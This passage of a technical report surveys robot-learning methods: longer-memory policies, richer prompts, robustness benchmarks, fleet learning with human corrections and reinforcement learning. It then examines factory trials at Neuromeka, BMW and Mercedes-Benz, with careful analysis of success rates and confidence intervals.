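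The longer memory helped. Jiang and colleagues reported that RoboTTT completed a toy car in 9 of 20 trials, compared with 3 of 20 for the model it was built on. On a ten-stage assembly lasting about five minutes, it succeeded in 2 of 10 trials, while none of the other policies succeeded. Extra history doesn't always help, though. When the researchers added just one earlier frame to the original model's input, its average progress on the car fell from 57% to 39.5%.

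A robot's own movements can also replace a demonstration. In *LocoFormer*, Liu, Pathak and Agarwal (2025) trained a controller for legged and wheeled robots through trial and error in simulation, using about 100,000 randomly generated robots with different proportions, masses and joint limits. The controller receives no exact description of its body, so it has to infer how the body works from recent commands and their effects.

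This lets the controller adjust to damage. When the researchers locked one knee of a four-legged robot, it tipped forward, then shifted its weight and walked on three legs after two or three seconds. After they cut off its lower legs, it stepped in place for seven or eight seconds, then moved forward with large swings of its thighs. In another test, a robot walking on two legs without ankle motors fell on its first trial. The record of the fall stayed in the controller's input, and by the third trial the robot walked steadily.

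In simulation, Liu and colleagues tested LocoFormer on ten robot models it had not been trained on. It scored 0.96 out of 1 for progress towards a goal, close to the 0.99 scored by controllers trained for each robot. A controller that was given information about the robot's geometry but had a short memory scored 0.78. The tests on damaged real robots were individual demonstrations, so they don't show how often the method works. Learning from a fall is much less acceptable when the robot is carrying something heavy or standing beside a person.

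### More detailed prompts

A prompt can specify an unfamiliar task better if it contains more than a short instruction. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues) describes a VLA from Physical Intelligence that can also receive the current step, images of how the scene should look shortly afterwards, and labels for speed, quality and mistakes. A separate model generates the images and refreshes them at least every four seconds.

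The labels let the policy train on poor demonstrations and failed attempts without learning to reproduce them by default. During training, each recording can carry a quality score from 1 to 5. When the robot works, the prompt specifies quality 5 and no mistakes. In a laundry-folding test, a policy trained without the labels could get worse as lower-quality recordings were added, while one trained with the labels kept improving.

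A person can also coach π0.7 through a task. It could not cook a sweet potato in an air fryer from a single general request, but it could follow instructions such as "open the air fryer" and "pick up the sweet potato". The researchers then trained a separate planner on the coaching instructions, and the planner guided the robot through the task without a person. This training changed the planner's weights but required no new recordings of robot movements.

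These results qualify S1's comparison between video and language. The 9% score measures how well one language-prompted policy handled unfamiliar tasks. It isn't a limit on what language prompts can achieve, because a person can divide a task into steps the robot can already perform. A video still saves the person from working out and describing those steps.

π0.7 also folded shirts on a pair of UR5e industrial arms, although all its folding data came from other robots. It succeeded 80% of the time. Ten experienced teleoperators, who had never folded a shirt with those arms, succeeded 80.6% of the time. The demonstrators on the smaller robots had often tilted the gripper to pick up the cloth, but π0.7 used a vertical grasp that suited the larger arms.

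Ai and colleagues report success rates often above 90% on tasks from the training data, and 60% to 80% on unfamiliar tasks or unfamiliar combinations of task and robot. They acknowledge that with such a large dataset, it is difficult to establish that a task is unfamiliar. A task may have no recordings of its own, but similar movements may appear under another label. The same uncertainty applies to GEN-1.5, whose developers looked for similar tasks by searching descriptions of almost 1.9 million scenes.

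### Recovering from mistakes and interruptions

A policy works in a closed loop when it uses new observations to correct its movements. π0.7 plans 50 movements at a time but carries out only the first 15 or 25 before it replaces the plan. On robots that make 50 movements per second, it replaces the plan every 0.3 or 0.5 seconds. A part sliding at 20 cm per second would travel 6 or 10 cm in that time. The robot can still catch up if the part stays within reach and the policy has learned suitable movements.

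Skild AI tested whether S1 could handle a changed scene by sliding objects away as the robot reached for them, swapping objects and changing the light. S1 completed the task in the examples shown, but the company didn't publish success rates for these disturbances. S1 and GEN-1.5 also sometimes improvise in ways nobody requested, which makes flexibility harder to test.

Retries can make a large difference over a long task. If one try succeeds with probability p and a miss leaves the objects unchanged, the probability of success within k independent tries is

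1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

For p = 66%, a step succeeds 88% of the time with up to two tries and 96% with up to three. Ten steps with up to three tries each would all succeed about 67% of the time, compared with 1.6% without retries. These figures don't predict S1's performance, because its 66% score may already include retries. Retrying also helps less in practice, because the same misjudgment can spoil every try and a dropped part may roll out of reach.

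The policy must also detect that it has failed. When RoboTTT missed a screw with its drill, it raised the arm, realigned the drill and tried again. The comparison policies went on to the next stage even though the screw was not tight.

Jiang and colleagues trained policies to recover in this way, using recordings in which a person took over after the robot made a mistake. Each policy kept the mistake in its memory but learned to imitate only the person's correction. The two policies that could use this method improved by an average of 33%, compared with 13% when they trained on the corrections alone. Once trained, a policy makes such corrections during a job without retraining.

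In another test, a person removed the toy car's roof or a tyre after the robot had fitted it. RoboTTT replaced the roof in 15 of 20 trials and the tyre in 18 of 20, while the original model replaced the roof in 10 and the tyre in 11. The training for all the policies included 30 minutes of these interruptions, so the results don't show how the policies would handle an entirely different kind of interruption.

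### Changes in light, layout and camera position

Robustness benchmarks measure how much a policy depends on the conditions in its training data. LIBERO is a widely used set of simulated tasks for a robot arm. Fei and colleagues built LIBERO-Plus from it, with 10,030 variants that change the camera, the arm's starting position, the written instruction, lighting, background, image quality or object layout.

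The table gives success rates in percent. The two OpenVLA-OFT rows come from Fei and colleagues. *RoboSeed* (2026) tested ABot-M0, and *ΔWAM* (2026) reports the results for π0.5 and for its own model.

| Model | No change | Camera | Arm's starting position | Lighting | Layout |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 56.4 | 31.9 | 88.7 | 74.2 |
| OpenVLA-OFT without a wrist camera | 95.3 | 10.4 | 38.7 | 76.8 | 69.9 |
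| ABot-M0 with Qwen3.5 | 96.8 | 65.7 | 60.8 | 94.9 | 79.1 |
| π0.5 | 96.9 | 75.4 | 77.5 | 96.9 | 85.7 |
| ΔWAM | 98.2 | 60.9 | 96.2 | 86.8 | 58.4 |

All five models succeed at least 95% of the time when nothing changes, but their weaknesses differ. *IndustrialVLA-Bench* (2026) tested six open models and also found that success on unchanged tasks doesn't guarantee success after a change. Xiaomi-Robotics-0 had the best average on the unchanged tasks but succeeded only 40% of the time after camera changes. Across all six models, success averaged 58% after camera changes and 60% after changes to the robot.

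Camera changes are difficult because they change where an object in the room appears in the image. If a camera turns by 10 degrees, an object one metre away appears to shift by about 18 cm, whereas dimmer light leaves it in the same part of the image. But some camera changes in LIBERO-Plus, such as moving the camera up to twice as far away, are much larger than an accidental knock would cause.

A camera on the robot's wrist helps because it moves with the gripper and keeps a close view of the object. When Fei and colleagues replaced the main camera's image with a black frame, three models with wrist cameras still succeeded in 43% to 67% of trials.

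Layout scores combine two changes: adding unrelated objects and moving the target object. Adding objects did little harm to several of the models that Fei and colleagues tested, but moving the target often caused a large drop, which suggests that the models had partly memorised where to reach. Combining changes generally hurt OpenVLA-OFT more than would be expected if their effects were independent. For example, if two changes each preserved 80% of successful runs, independent effects would leave 64% after both.

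More varied training data can fix some of these weaknesses before the robot goes into use. Fei and colleagues fine-tuned a version of OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 successful runs in altered scenes. Success after camera changes rose from 55.6% to 92.8%, but success from different starting positions rose only from 21.7% to 30.3%. The same automated process generated both the training and test variations, so the improvement may be smaller for other kinds of change.

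Overall scores need to be checked against the results for each type of change. *ΔWAM* reports an overall score of 87.8% on LIBERO-Plus, ahead of 85.7% for π0.5. But the model's success rates for the seven types of change average 83.4%. Weighting them by the number of variants listed in *RoboSeed* gives at most about 84%, which would put the model behind π0.5.

Results also vary between benchmarks. On RoboTwin 2.0-Plus, which tests two-armed robots, π0.5 succeeded only 49.6% of the time after lighting changes, compared with 96.9% on LIBERO-Plus. ΔWAM reached 91.3% after layout changes, up from 58.4%, but only 19.1% after camera changes. *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) similarly concludes from earlier benchmarks that policies are usually more sensitive to the camera's viewpoint and the starting positions of the robot and objects than to lighting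 or background.

Lighting tests on real robots can be misleading because cameras adjust to the light. *Camera equalisation of an 11.5x drop in environmental illuminance* (2026) tested four policies on a low-cost arm before and after cutting the room light to about one eleventh. The recorded images were barely darker, so the experiment did little to test whether the policies could handle dark images. Coloured light may be harder to handle. In an ingredient-moving task on a real robot in *ΔWAM*, the average progress score of the π0.5 policy fell from 0.73 under normal light to 0.10 under green light, although each score comes from only three trials.

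*Dynamics-Aware Meta-Imitation for Generalization to Unseen Robotic Manipulation* (2026) tested how changes in light and camera position affect a real robot guided by reference demonstrations. Reducing the light from about 300 to 27 lux lowered success from 49 of 50 trials to 46. With the camera turned by about 13 degrees, the robot succeeded in 11 of 50. It had reference demonstrations recorded from the new viewpoint, so fresh demonstrations were not enough to correct for the moved camera.

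## How do robots keep learning after they are installed?

A new demonstration in the prompt can't fix every weakness, as the test with the turned camera showed. For a lasting improvement, engineers usually have to change the policy's weights. An installed robot's own runs are valuable training data because they contain the situations the policy actually reaches. In fleet learning, many robots pool their runs to update one shared policy.

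A recording of a failed run doesn't show what the robot should have done, so training needs more information. A person can provide it by demonstrating the right movement, which is the most laborious option. Reinforcement learning can work with much less information, such as a label for whether the run succeeded. Engineers can also use these labels to pick out the fleet's successful runs and use them as new demonstrations.

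### Corrections from a person

DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, collects corrections in rounds:

1. An expert performs the task, and engineers train a first policy on the demonstrations.
2. The policy performs the task while a computer records the situations it reaches.
3. The expert labels each situation with the action they would have taken.
4. The engineers add these labels to all the earlier data and train a new policy on the whole collection.
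5. They repeat steps 2 to 4 and keep the policy that performs best in validation.

Suppose a policy often stops the gripper 1 cm to the left of a hole. The original demonstrations don't include this position, because the expert always arrived above the hole. One round of DAgger adds it to the data with the label "move 1 cm to the right", so the next policy can correct the error before it leads to another unfamiliar situation. The error rate e is now measured in situations that the policy itself reaches, so the gap between the policy's performance and the expert's can grow with ueT instead of eT².

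A poor early policy may lead the robot into situations that a better one would never reach, so the expert can control the robot part of the time in the early rounds. But Ross and colleagues found that giving the policy full control right after the first demonstrations often worked best.

Their guarantee requires a number of rounds that grows roughly in proportion to uT, on the order of 100 rounds for a 100-step task with u = 1. The network must also be able to imitate the expert well across all the collected situations, otherwise e stays high. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, points out that the bounds don't guarantee good performance from limited data.

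Step 3 is awkward on a real machine because the expert has to give commands that the machine doesn't follow. In *HG-DAgger*, Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018) argue that this is less safe and produces worse labels, since the controls seem to lag. In their human-gated version, a person watches the robot, takes over when it struggles and then hands back control. The person's actions during the takeover become the new training data. This worked better than both DAgger and behaviour cloning in simulated and real driving tests.

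Human gating requires someone to watch every robot, while other versions let the robot request help. ThriftyDAgger, for example, requests help when several networks disagree about the next action or when the estimated chance of finishing the task is low. *TimelyDAgger* (2026) identifies takeover timing as a key influence on how useful the corrections are. If the robot requests help too late, it may already have dropped the part.

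Chao Yu, Shu'ang Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Fleet Experience*, measured how much corrections help on five tasks with two-armed robots from the Chinese company AgiBot. Policies trained on demonstrations alone succeeded in 36.3% of trials on average. Corrections collected on several robots, with a person deciding when to take over, raised this to 81.0%. The team left out the first moments of each takeover, when people may hesitate or move the controls abruptly.

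Corrections from a single robot reduced success on a stool-assembly task from 63.3% to 1.7%, possibly because the policy had adapted too closely to that robot's surroundings and its operator's habits. Success reached 80.0% with corrections from eight robots but fell back to 63.3% with 16. The researchers suggest that people may not have been able to supervise that many robots well.

Corrections also do little to make a robot faster. A takeover interrupts the task, and even skilled operators intervene inconsistently. The Physical Intelligence study *π∗0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) therefore used corrections mainly to fix large mistakes and left the finer details to reinforcement learning.

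### Rewards and values

In reinforcement learning, a policy learns to collect as much reward as possible, where reward is a number that measures how well the robot is doing. Amin and colleagues subtract 1 for every time step until the task ends, then subtract a large penalty if the robot has failed. The robot therefore gets the highest total by completing the task quickly.

A person only has to label the whole run as a success or failure, but that label doesn't show which of several thousand movements caused the outcome. To estimate this, engineers train a value function, a network that predicts the total future reward from a given situation. For example, if the robot is 100 steps from success, the value is −100.

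The advantage of a group of movements compares the outcome with what the value function expected:

advantage = reward collected + value afterwards − value before

Suppose the value rises from −100 to −80 over ten steps. The robot has collected a reward of −10, so the advantage is −10 − 80 + 100 = 10, which means its movements saved ten steps. If the value had stayed at −100, the advantage would have been −10, because the robot would have used ten steps without getting closer to the goal.

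The next step is to make good actions more likely without moving too far from the old policy. A standard formula for this is

π∗(a|s) ∝ π_old(a|s) · exp(Q(s,a)/λ)

Here π_old(a|s) is the old probability of action a in situation s, and π∗ is the improved policy. Q(s,a) is the total reward expected after taking that action. The sign ∝ means the results must still be scaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. A smaller λ changes the policy more.

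If two equally likely actions have Q values of 1 and 0, and λ = 0.5, their new weights are 0.5 × e² ≈ 3.69 and 0.5 × e⁰ = 0.5. Dividing each by the total of 4.19 gives probabilities of about 88% and 12%. With λ = 2, the probabilities would be about 62% and 38%.

The formula can make a rare good movement common, but it can't introduce a new one, because an action that the old policy never takes keeps a probability of zero. The formula also depends on accurate Q values, and a policy may learn to exploit a faulty success signal.

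### π∗0.6: practice in batches

This formula is hard to apply directly to a flow-matching policy because the probability of a particular action chunk is difficult to calculate. Amin and colleagues avoid this calculation with a method called RECAP. The value function estimates the advantage of each recorded action, and based on that estimate, software adds "Advantage: positive" or "Advantage: negative" to the policy's input during training. When the robot is on the job, the policy always receives the positive label.

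Like π0.7's quality labels, these labels let the policy learn from bad runs as well as good ones. Human corrections always get the positive label, which assumes that the person's movements were good.

The team repeatedly collects runs, then retrains the value function and the policy. Each round uses all the data collected for the task so far and starts from the original pretrained model, because starting from the latest version could let the policy drift over several rounds.

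When making espresso and folding varied laundry, π∗0.6 completed more than twice as many tasks per hour after practice as the same model trained on demonstrations of the task. Its failure rate was roughly half as high. Success exceeded 90% on every task except varied laundry.

The clearest test of learning without corrections was a simpler laundry task, folding T-shirts and shorts. Four robots collected 300 runs in each of two rounds, with no interventions. The number of items they folded per hour rose by 50%. In a stricter test, the robot had to fold a T-shirt with its collar facing up, starting from a position that often caused mistakes. After two rounds of 600 runs each, it succeeded 97% of the time.

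More practice didn't always make the robot faster straight away. For cardboard boxes, each round consisted of 600 autonomous runs and 360 with interventions. After the first round, the success rate improved, but the robot completed fewer boxes per hour. Output doubled only after the second round.

People graded the runs, put the objects back for the next attempt, and took over during some of the box runs. Retraining happened between batches.

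### Learning While Deploying: one policy for 16 robots

A robot trained in batches has to wait for the next round of training before it benefits from its experience. Wang, Li and colleagues shortened this delay in *Learning while Deploying* (May 2026) and trained one policy for several tasks at once. They connected 16 two-armed AgiBot robots to a central computer, and the robots practised eight tasks. Four involved restocking groceries. The other four were brewing tea, making fruit juice, mixing cocktails and packing shoes, which usually took three to five minutes each.

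The policy first trained on 652.5 hours of recordings. These included demonstrations, earlier robot runs, and 188 hours in which people deliberately explored ways to fail. The fleet then practised for four hours and collected about 60 robot-hours of new data.

During practice, the central computer sent the robots a new version of the policy every 50 training steps. In an eight-hour run, a finished recording typically became available for training after 41 seconds, and a new policy reached the robots after 38 seconds. Each robot loaded the new version between attempts, so consecutive attempts could use different weights.

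The robots receive a reward of 1 if they complete a task and 0 otherwise. They plan in one-second action chunks, so a three-minute task contains about 180 chunks, and only the last one can earn a reward. The system's first component, Distributional Implicit Value Learning, spreads this information back to the earlier chunks. It trains a scoring network towards

Q(s,a) ≈ r + γ · V(s′)

where r is the reward during the chunk, s′ is the situation at its end, and γ is a discount of about 0.997 per chunk. If the last chunk led to success, the situation before it gets a high value, which then raises the score of the chunk before that, and so on.

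To estimate V(s′), the system uses a second network that predicts the whole range of scores that recorded actions received in such a situation. Suppose seven out of ten recorded actions scored 0.2 and three scored 0.9. The average is 0.41, which hides the good option. The system can instead use a quantile, such as the score that 80% of the actions don't exceed, which is 0.9 here.

The system uses quantiles to keep its estimate tied to recorded actions. Choosing the highest score among all possible actions would be risky, because the network might badly overrate a movement nobody has tried. When the predicted scores are widely spread, the system chooses a lower quantile to avoid overestimating.

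The second component, Q-learning with Adjoint Matching, uses the scores to improve the policy. The scoring network can calculate which small corrections to an action chunk would raise its score, such as moving a cup slightly to the left. But a flow-matching policy builds the chunk from noise over several steps, and sending a correction back through all of them is slow and unstable. Adjoint matching turns the correction into a separate training target for each step, and the policy learns these targets in much the same way as it learned from demonstrations. The overall target is the exponential formula above, with λ = 2 and π_old as the policy trained on the original demonstrations.

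The table gives average scores out of 1. All the methods started from the same type of VLA.

| Training | Four grocery tasks | Four long tasks |
|---|---:|---:|
| Demonstrations only | 0.84 | 0.68 |
| Human-gated corrections | 0.96 | 0.73 |
| RECAP | 0.95 | 0.77 |
| Learning While Deploying, before fleet practice | 0.97 | 0.79 |
| Learning While Deploying, after fleet practice | 0.99 | 0.91 |

The average over all eight tasks was 95%, but this combines two kinds of score. On the grocery tasks, the robot got credit only if it completed the task. On the long tasks, evaluators scored each step as 1 for a success, 0.5 for a small flaw or a single retry, and 0 for a failure.

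The 0.91 score on the long tasks, like S1's scores per step, doesn't measure the share of tasks completed. If the robot had a 91% chance of completing each of six independent steps, it would complete the whole task 57% of the time. If it lost points only for small flaws and retries, it could have completed every task.

Fleet practice made little difference on the grocery tasks, where scores were already near the maximum, but it raised the score on the long tasks from 0.79 to 0.91. When Wang and colleagues had the value function predict a single number instead of a range, the score on the long tasks after practice was only 0.78.

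People still took over when a run needed correction, and training relied on success and failure labels. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their learning method doesn't explicitly account for safety. The reward depends only on completing the task, so a dangerous movement goes unpenalized unless it makes the run fail.

### Collective Experience Learning: copying the fleet's successes

Collective Experience Learning (Yu and colleagues, October 2026) starts from a policy trained on demonstrations and corrections, but people supply no movements after that. The robots' successful runs become the new demonstrations, and the system uses failed runs to help find the most useful parts of the successful ones.

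1. An operator labels each run as a success or failure.
2. For a failure, the software takes up to three seconds of camera images and joint positions from just before the end of the run.
3. It searches the fleet's successful runs for the ten most similar sections. A matching section can take up to twice as long as the failed one.
4. It extends each match by a second in both directions and makes training draw on these sections more often.
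5. The policy learns the successful movements through behaviour cloning, and the robots receive the updated version.

In a phone-packaging task, one robot kept adjusting the angle of the box's lid, but the lid still fell over. The search found runs in which robots had placed the lid correctly. Extra training on the parts of those runs that show the lid being placed focuses on a difficult step, and the policy never imitates the failed movements.

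With this selection and with 16 robots, success at phone packaging rose from 79.2% to 86.7%. When the researchers turned off the search and drew evenly on all the successful runs, success fell to 64.2%. Copying successful runs can therefore leave a policy worse than before.

The search also needs a successful run that resembles the failure. A small fleet may not have one, which could explain why the smallest fleets ended up below the starting rate of 79.2%:

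| Robots practising phone packaging | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 | 96 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Success rate after practice (%) | 50.8 | 70.8 | 86.7 | 92.5 | 95.0 | 98.3 |

Each robot practised for the same length of time, so larger fleets also collected more data. The experiment doesn't show whether a small fleet could reach the same result by practising for longer. A factory with only a few robots can't assume this method will improve them.

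For every task, Yu and colleagues tested the policy on two robots that had not contributed training data, with 60 trials on each. This checks whether the skill transfers to another robot of the same model, but does not test transfer to a different model. Policies trained with the largest fleets had success rates between 93.3% and 99.2% across the five tasks. For phone packaging, the policy succeeded in 118 of 120 trials (98.3%), with a 95% confidence interval of about 94% to 99.5%.

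Six people teleoperating the robots succeeded at phone packaging 75% of the time on average. One succeeded in 5 of 20 attempts, while the two best each succeeded in 19. The policy's lead over a skilled operator is therefore much smaller than its lead over the group's average.

The comparison with reinforcement learning is also uneven. RECAP reached 75.0% on phone packaging after only one round of training, which used 458 new runs and the earlier correction data. The 96-robot fleet collected 9,834 runs in a single day. The results show that copying successes can work very well with a large fleet, but they don't show that it makes better use of each run than reinforcement learning does.

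Faults were frequent because the fleet had so many robots. That day, 22 robots had 30 faults between them, mostly in computers or networks. If faults that happened together are counted as one, the fleet had a new local problem every 22 minutes on average. The system restarted the software of the affected robots while the others kept working, and the fleet lost only 1.3% of its working time to faults. If every robot had needed to finish its run before each update, the fleet would have collected only about a third as many runs.

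Restarts can be hazardous because the policy runs on remote servers, so a movement calculated from a camera image taken before a crash could arrive after the robot has restarted. To keep the robot from making that movement, the system attaches an identifier to each request and discards replies meant for the earlier process.

The method still required a lot of human work, although nobody corrected the robots' movements. Operators labelled the runs, reset the scenes and watched for safety problems. The fleet completed 24 runs per minute, so someone at the site had to label a run about every 2.5 seconds.

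### Supervised practice and learning in a customer's factory

In these studies, Physical Intelligence's and AgiBot's robots learned under human supervision. Yu and colleagues' 96 robots all worked at one site, with staff on hand. π∗0.6 assembled boxes that a factory used for packaging, but Physical Intelligence improved the policy through batches of practice that people had graded.

Learning without supervision in a customer's factory would be harder. Nobody would be there to grade each attempt, clear up after a failure or take over in time. A production line could do some of this work, such as using a test station to check whether a plug is connected and a conveyor to bring the next part. But someone would still have to remove a jammed part, and each failed attempt could ruin a product meant for sale.

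In November 2025, AgiBot announced that it had brought reinforcement learning to a pilot line at the electronics manufacturer Longcheer. The Robot Report describes the line as active, and Ubergizmo (2025) reports that AgiBot says it tested the system under "near-production conditions". *Agibot reinforcement learning in industrial robotics* (Payne, 2025) reports the company's claim that robots there can learn new skills within tens of minutes. It is unclear how closely people supervised the robots, so the project isn't firm evidence that they can learn without supervision.

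AgiBot's robots returned to Longcheer in June 2026 and inspected tablet computers on a commercial line during a six-day live broadcast (Zhang, 2026, *China's AgiBot Ships 15,000th Humanoid Robot as Factory Livestream Test Concludes*). AgiBot presented this as a test under real production conditions, where materials shift and people and equipment keep moving. However, a robot can do such work with fixed weights, so success on the line doesn't show that the robots were learning there.

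## How well do these robots perform in factories?

A factory needs to know whether a robot succeeds often enough and works fast enough, even if it is still learning. The best evidence comes from live production, where the robot must handle the parts, pace and people of an ordinary working day. In a test cell, engineers use real parts but control the lighting and decide where each part starts. A staged demonstration can show that a robot can do a task, but the company chooses what to show, and viewers usually can't tell how many attempts failed.

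### Live production on Neuromeka's motor line

The cable station that Kim and colleagues built for Neuromeka ran on a working production line, where people loaded parts and took away finished motors. It has two arms, one with a gripper and one with a soldering iron. A conventional program sets the order of the steps, and the arms replay stored motions for any step that is the same each time.

Neural networks control only the parts of the job that vary. One network guides the gripper over a motor until the wrist camera shows the three holes in the right orientation. A second inserts the cable, and a third brings the soldering iron to the joint. The second and third networks also estimate the probability that their step is complete, and the program moves on when the estimate passes 95%.

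These networks needed about 8 minutes of recordings for grasping, just under 20 for insertion and about 4 for soldering. The engineers used another 9 minutes of recordings to train a network to find the holes. The cameras can't reliably distinguish a stuck cable from an inserted one, so they also put a force sensor under the motor. When the force gets too high, the robot pulls the cable back by 2.5 to 4 mm and tries again.

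The station produced 108 motors in 5 hours and 10 minutes, excluding three stoppages, one for jammed solder and two because the operator had forgotten to load cables. The robot took an average of 159 seconds per motor, compared with 141 seconds for experienced workers. The robot's average excludes time it spent slowed or paused because someone was nearby. Dividing the 5 hours and 10 minutes by 108 gives about 172 seconds per motor.

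This gap mostly disappears over a full shift because people take breaks. Kim and colleagues assume that a person rests for 10 minutes after every 50 minutes of work, so an eight-hour shift contains 400 minutes of work, enough for about 170 motors. The robot takes 172 seconds per motor and would make about 167 by working the whole shift without a break, or fewer if it had more stoppages.

The larger gain comes from freeing the operator. Previously, one person ran the board-dipping machine, soldered the cables and checked the finished motors in turn, which took about 319 seconds per motor. With the robot soldering, these jobs can overlap, and the researchers estimate that this stage would take 160 to 176 seconds. That would nearly double the stage's output but save only about 5% of the 53 minutes it takes to make a motor.

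### The two failures in 324 operations

The robot carried out 324 insertion-and-soldering operations, three per motor, and 322 (99.4%) succeeded. The paper's abstract presents this per-operation rate as the share of products that passed quality control. Both failures involved the black cable, and each motor has only one, so two motors had a bad joint and 106 of 108 (98.1%) were right the first time. An operator found both faults during routine checks and repaired each in about 47 seconds.

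The failures happened the same way. The tip of the cable caught on the edge of the hole, and the robot kept pushing until the cable bent and suddenly snapped in. As the cable vibrated, it was briefly in the fully inserted position. The network signaled success at that moment, so the program stopped the insertion, and the cable then settled only partway into the hole. It came loose when the robot went on to the next steps.

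The engineers later changed the program so that the success signal has to last half a second. They also added checks for seven other faults, such as a missing cable or a motor of the wrong size. In tests with deliberately caused faults, most checks were right at least 96% of the time, but the check for failed soldering was right only 78%. None of these checks was active during the 108-motor run, so its results don't show how well the improved station works.

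Two failures are also too few to estimate the failure rate precisely. The 95% confidence interval is about 0.1% to 2.2% per operation, and the run lasted less than one shift.

The joints were good. They had to hold a 2.5 kg load for a minute and pass an electrical test. In a blind comparison, 50 people each picked the two best-looking motors out of six. The robot had soldered two of the six, and these received 78 of the 100 votes, compared with about 33 expected by chance. But two motors are too few to show how consistent the robot's work was over the whole run.

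AgiBot's six-day broadcast from Longcheer's tablet line in Nanchang covered a longer period, but comparing those robots' reliability with Neuromeka's would also require the number of attempts, failures and human interventions.

### BMW parts in a test cell

The Mimic Robotics and BMW project covered more varied work than Neuromeka's station, but under easier conditions. Chisari and colleagues found about 40 manual tasks in car factories that robots might take over. They trained their world-action model, FLUX-mimic, on the project's 295.8 hours of recordings, then tested it in a dedicated cell with uniform lighting and a plain, unchanging background.

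The table shows how often each policy completed the whole task on a pair of robot arms with five-fingered hands. Each policy had 20 attempts per task, or 18 for the wire harness. FLUX-mimic and π0.5 each learned all four tasks, unlike the single-task policies.

| Task | FLUX-mimic | Single-task policies | π0.5 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Mount a control unit on a bracket | 85% | 50% | 0% |
| Insert a control unit into a fixture | 85% | 35% | 30% |
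| Sort foam parts into slots | 100% | 70% | 75% |
| Clip a wire harness to a door panel | 61.1% | 55.6% | 5.6% |
| Average | 82.8% | 52.6% | 27.6% |

FLUX-mimic did best on every task, but on the wire harness it led by only one success in 18 attempts. Even for the control-unit tasks, the 95% confidence interval for its success rate is wide, from about 62% to 97%.

FLUX-mimic also had advantages in this comparison that have little to do with predicting video. Its earlier training included industrial recordings, unlike that of π0.5. π0.5 had also learned mainly from robots with two-fingered grippers, so it had to adapt to a new kind of hand. On a second robot, which had two-fingered grippers, both models averaged 60% over two tasks. FLUX-mimic was better at inserting the control unit into the fixture (70% against 60%) and worse at mounting it on the bracket (50% against 60%).

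The researchers also measured how much robot data FLUX-mimic needs to sort the foam parts. After one hour of teleoperated demonstrations, it succeeded in 45% of 40 attempts. Success rose to 77.5% after two hours and 95% after eight. It was 92.5% after 32 hours, but that small drop could easily be chance. Between one and 32 hours, the single-task policy's success rate rose from 7.5% to 70%, and π0.5's rose from 2.5% to 82.5%.

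A factory may need more than two hours of data to automate a new task. FLUX-mimic's video network had already trained on all of the project's recordings, including videos of the foam task. The two hours of data only taught the policy how to move for that task. The experiment doesn't show how many hours the model would need for a part that had never appeared in its training videos.

Chisari and colleagues tested the effect of video prediction separately by training the model with and without the video loss (λ = 1 and λ = 0 in the formula for world-action models). Both versions started from the same video network. The version trained with the video loss sorted the foam parts in all 20 attempts, and the other did so in 13. If the two were equally good, a gap this large would occur less than 1% of the time. This is good evidence that video prediction helped with this task, although the researchers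 trained each version only once and didn't repeat the test on the other three tasks.

### The Mercedes-Benz trial

Google DeepMind's trial with Mercedes-Benz took place on working car production lines, but the published results are much less detailed. The trial used Gemini Robotics 2.5, which Parada (2026) presents in *Gemini Robotics 2.5* as Google DeepMind's most capable VLA. According to 凤凰网's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), the model controlled Apollo 2, a humanoid robot made by the American company Apptronik, at plants in Kecskemét, Hungary, and Sindelfingen, Germany. The robot picked metal brackets out of bulk bins and put them into containers in the order the production line needed them, succeeding 96% of the time.

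The company called the trial a proof of concept and, as 凤凰网 notes, didn't disclose the number of attempts, how long the task took or how fast the line ran. A success rate is less certain when it is based on fewer attempts. If the robot succeeded in 24 of 25 attempts, the 95% confidence interval for its success rate would run from about 80% to 99.9%. With 960 successes in 1,000 attempts, it would run from about 95% to 97%.

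The robot had also been specially prepared. In 宋子乔's *谷歌，上线最强机器人模型* (2026), Apptronik's chief executive, Jeff Cardenas, says that a few weeks of further training improved the model's performance considerably, and that performance fell only slightly on the real line. Apptronik had also worked with Mercedes-Benz before. According to heise online's *Humanoid robots*, Apptronik's robots had been on trial at Kecskemét and Berlin for about a year when the carmaker decided to buy a stake in the company.

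Laboratory results for the same model vary widely between tasks. 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026) gives success rates of 93% for closing a toolbox, 75% for taking down a hanging cup and 52% for sweeping rubbish into a dustpan. The previous model succeeded 29% of the time with the cup and never at the other two tasks. A plant manager therefore can't assume that the 96% success rate for sorting brackets will carry over to another job.

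### Atlas and S1

Plans and demonstrations provide weaker evidence. At the CES trade show in January 2026, Hyundai announced that Atlas, the humanoid robot from its subsidiary Boston Dynamics, would start sequencing parts at Hyundai's plant in Georgia in 2028 and move on to assembly by 2030. Atlas walked around the stage, but the Associated Press reported that an engineer was steering it remotely, so the demonstration showed the robot's physical abilities but not how well a policy could control it.

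Skild AI's S1 is reportedly already in use at an NVIDIA factory, which suggests that someone there finds it useful, but we can't tell from this how often the robot fails or how much help it gets. The 66% success rate per step comes from Skild AI's own tests on unfamiliar tasks, so the robot could succeed much more often on a factory task it has had extra training on.

### What 96% means over a shift

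A success rate is easier to judge as failures per shift. An eight-hour shift has time for about 181 cycles of 159 seconds. If 4% of them fail, the robot fails about seven times, or once every 66 minutes on average. The chance of completing all 181 cycles without a failure is 0.96¹⁸¹, or about 0.06%.

The table applies Neuromeka's cycle time to other success rates. The robots did different jobs, so it compares the rates and not the robots.

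| Success per cycle | Where the rate comes from | Failures per shift | Average time between failures |
|---:|---|---:|---:|
| 82.8% | FLUX-mimic's average in the test cell | 31 | 15 minutes |
| 96% | The Mercedes-Benz trial | 7 | 66 minutes |
| 98.1% | Complete motors at Neuromeka | 3 | 2 hours 23 minutes |
| 99.9% | Hypothetical | 0.2 | 44 hours |

Picking up a bracket probably takes far less than 159 seconds. At 20 seconds per attempt, the robot would make 1,440 attempts in a shift and fail about 58 times. The 96% could refer to single brackets or full containers. If it refers to single brackets, and failures are independent, the robot would fill a container of ten correctly only about 66% of the time.

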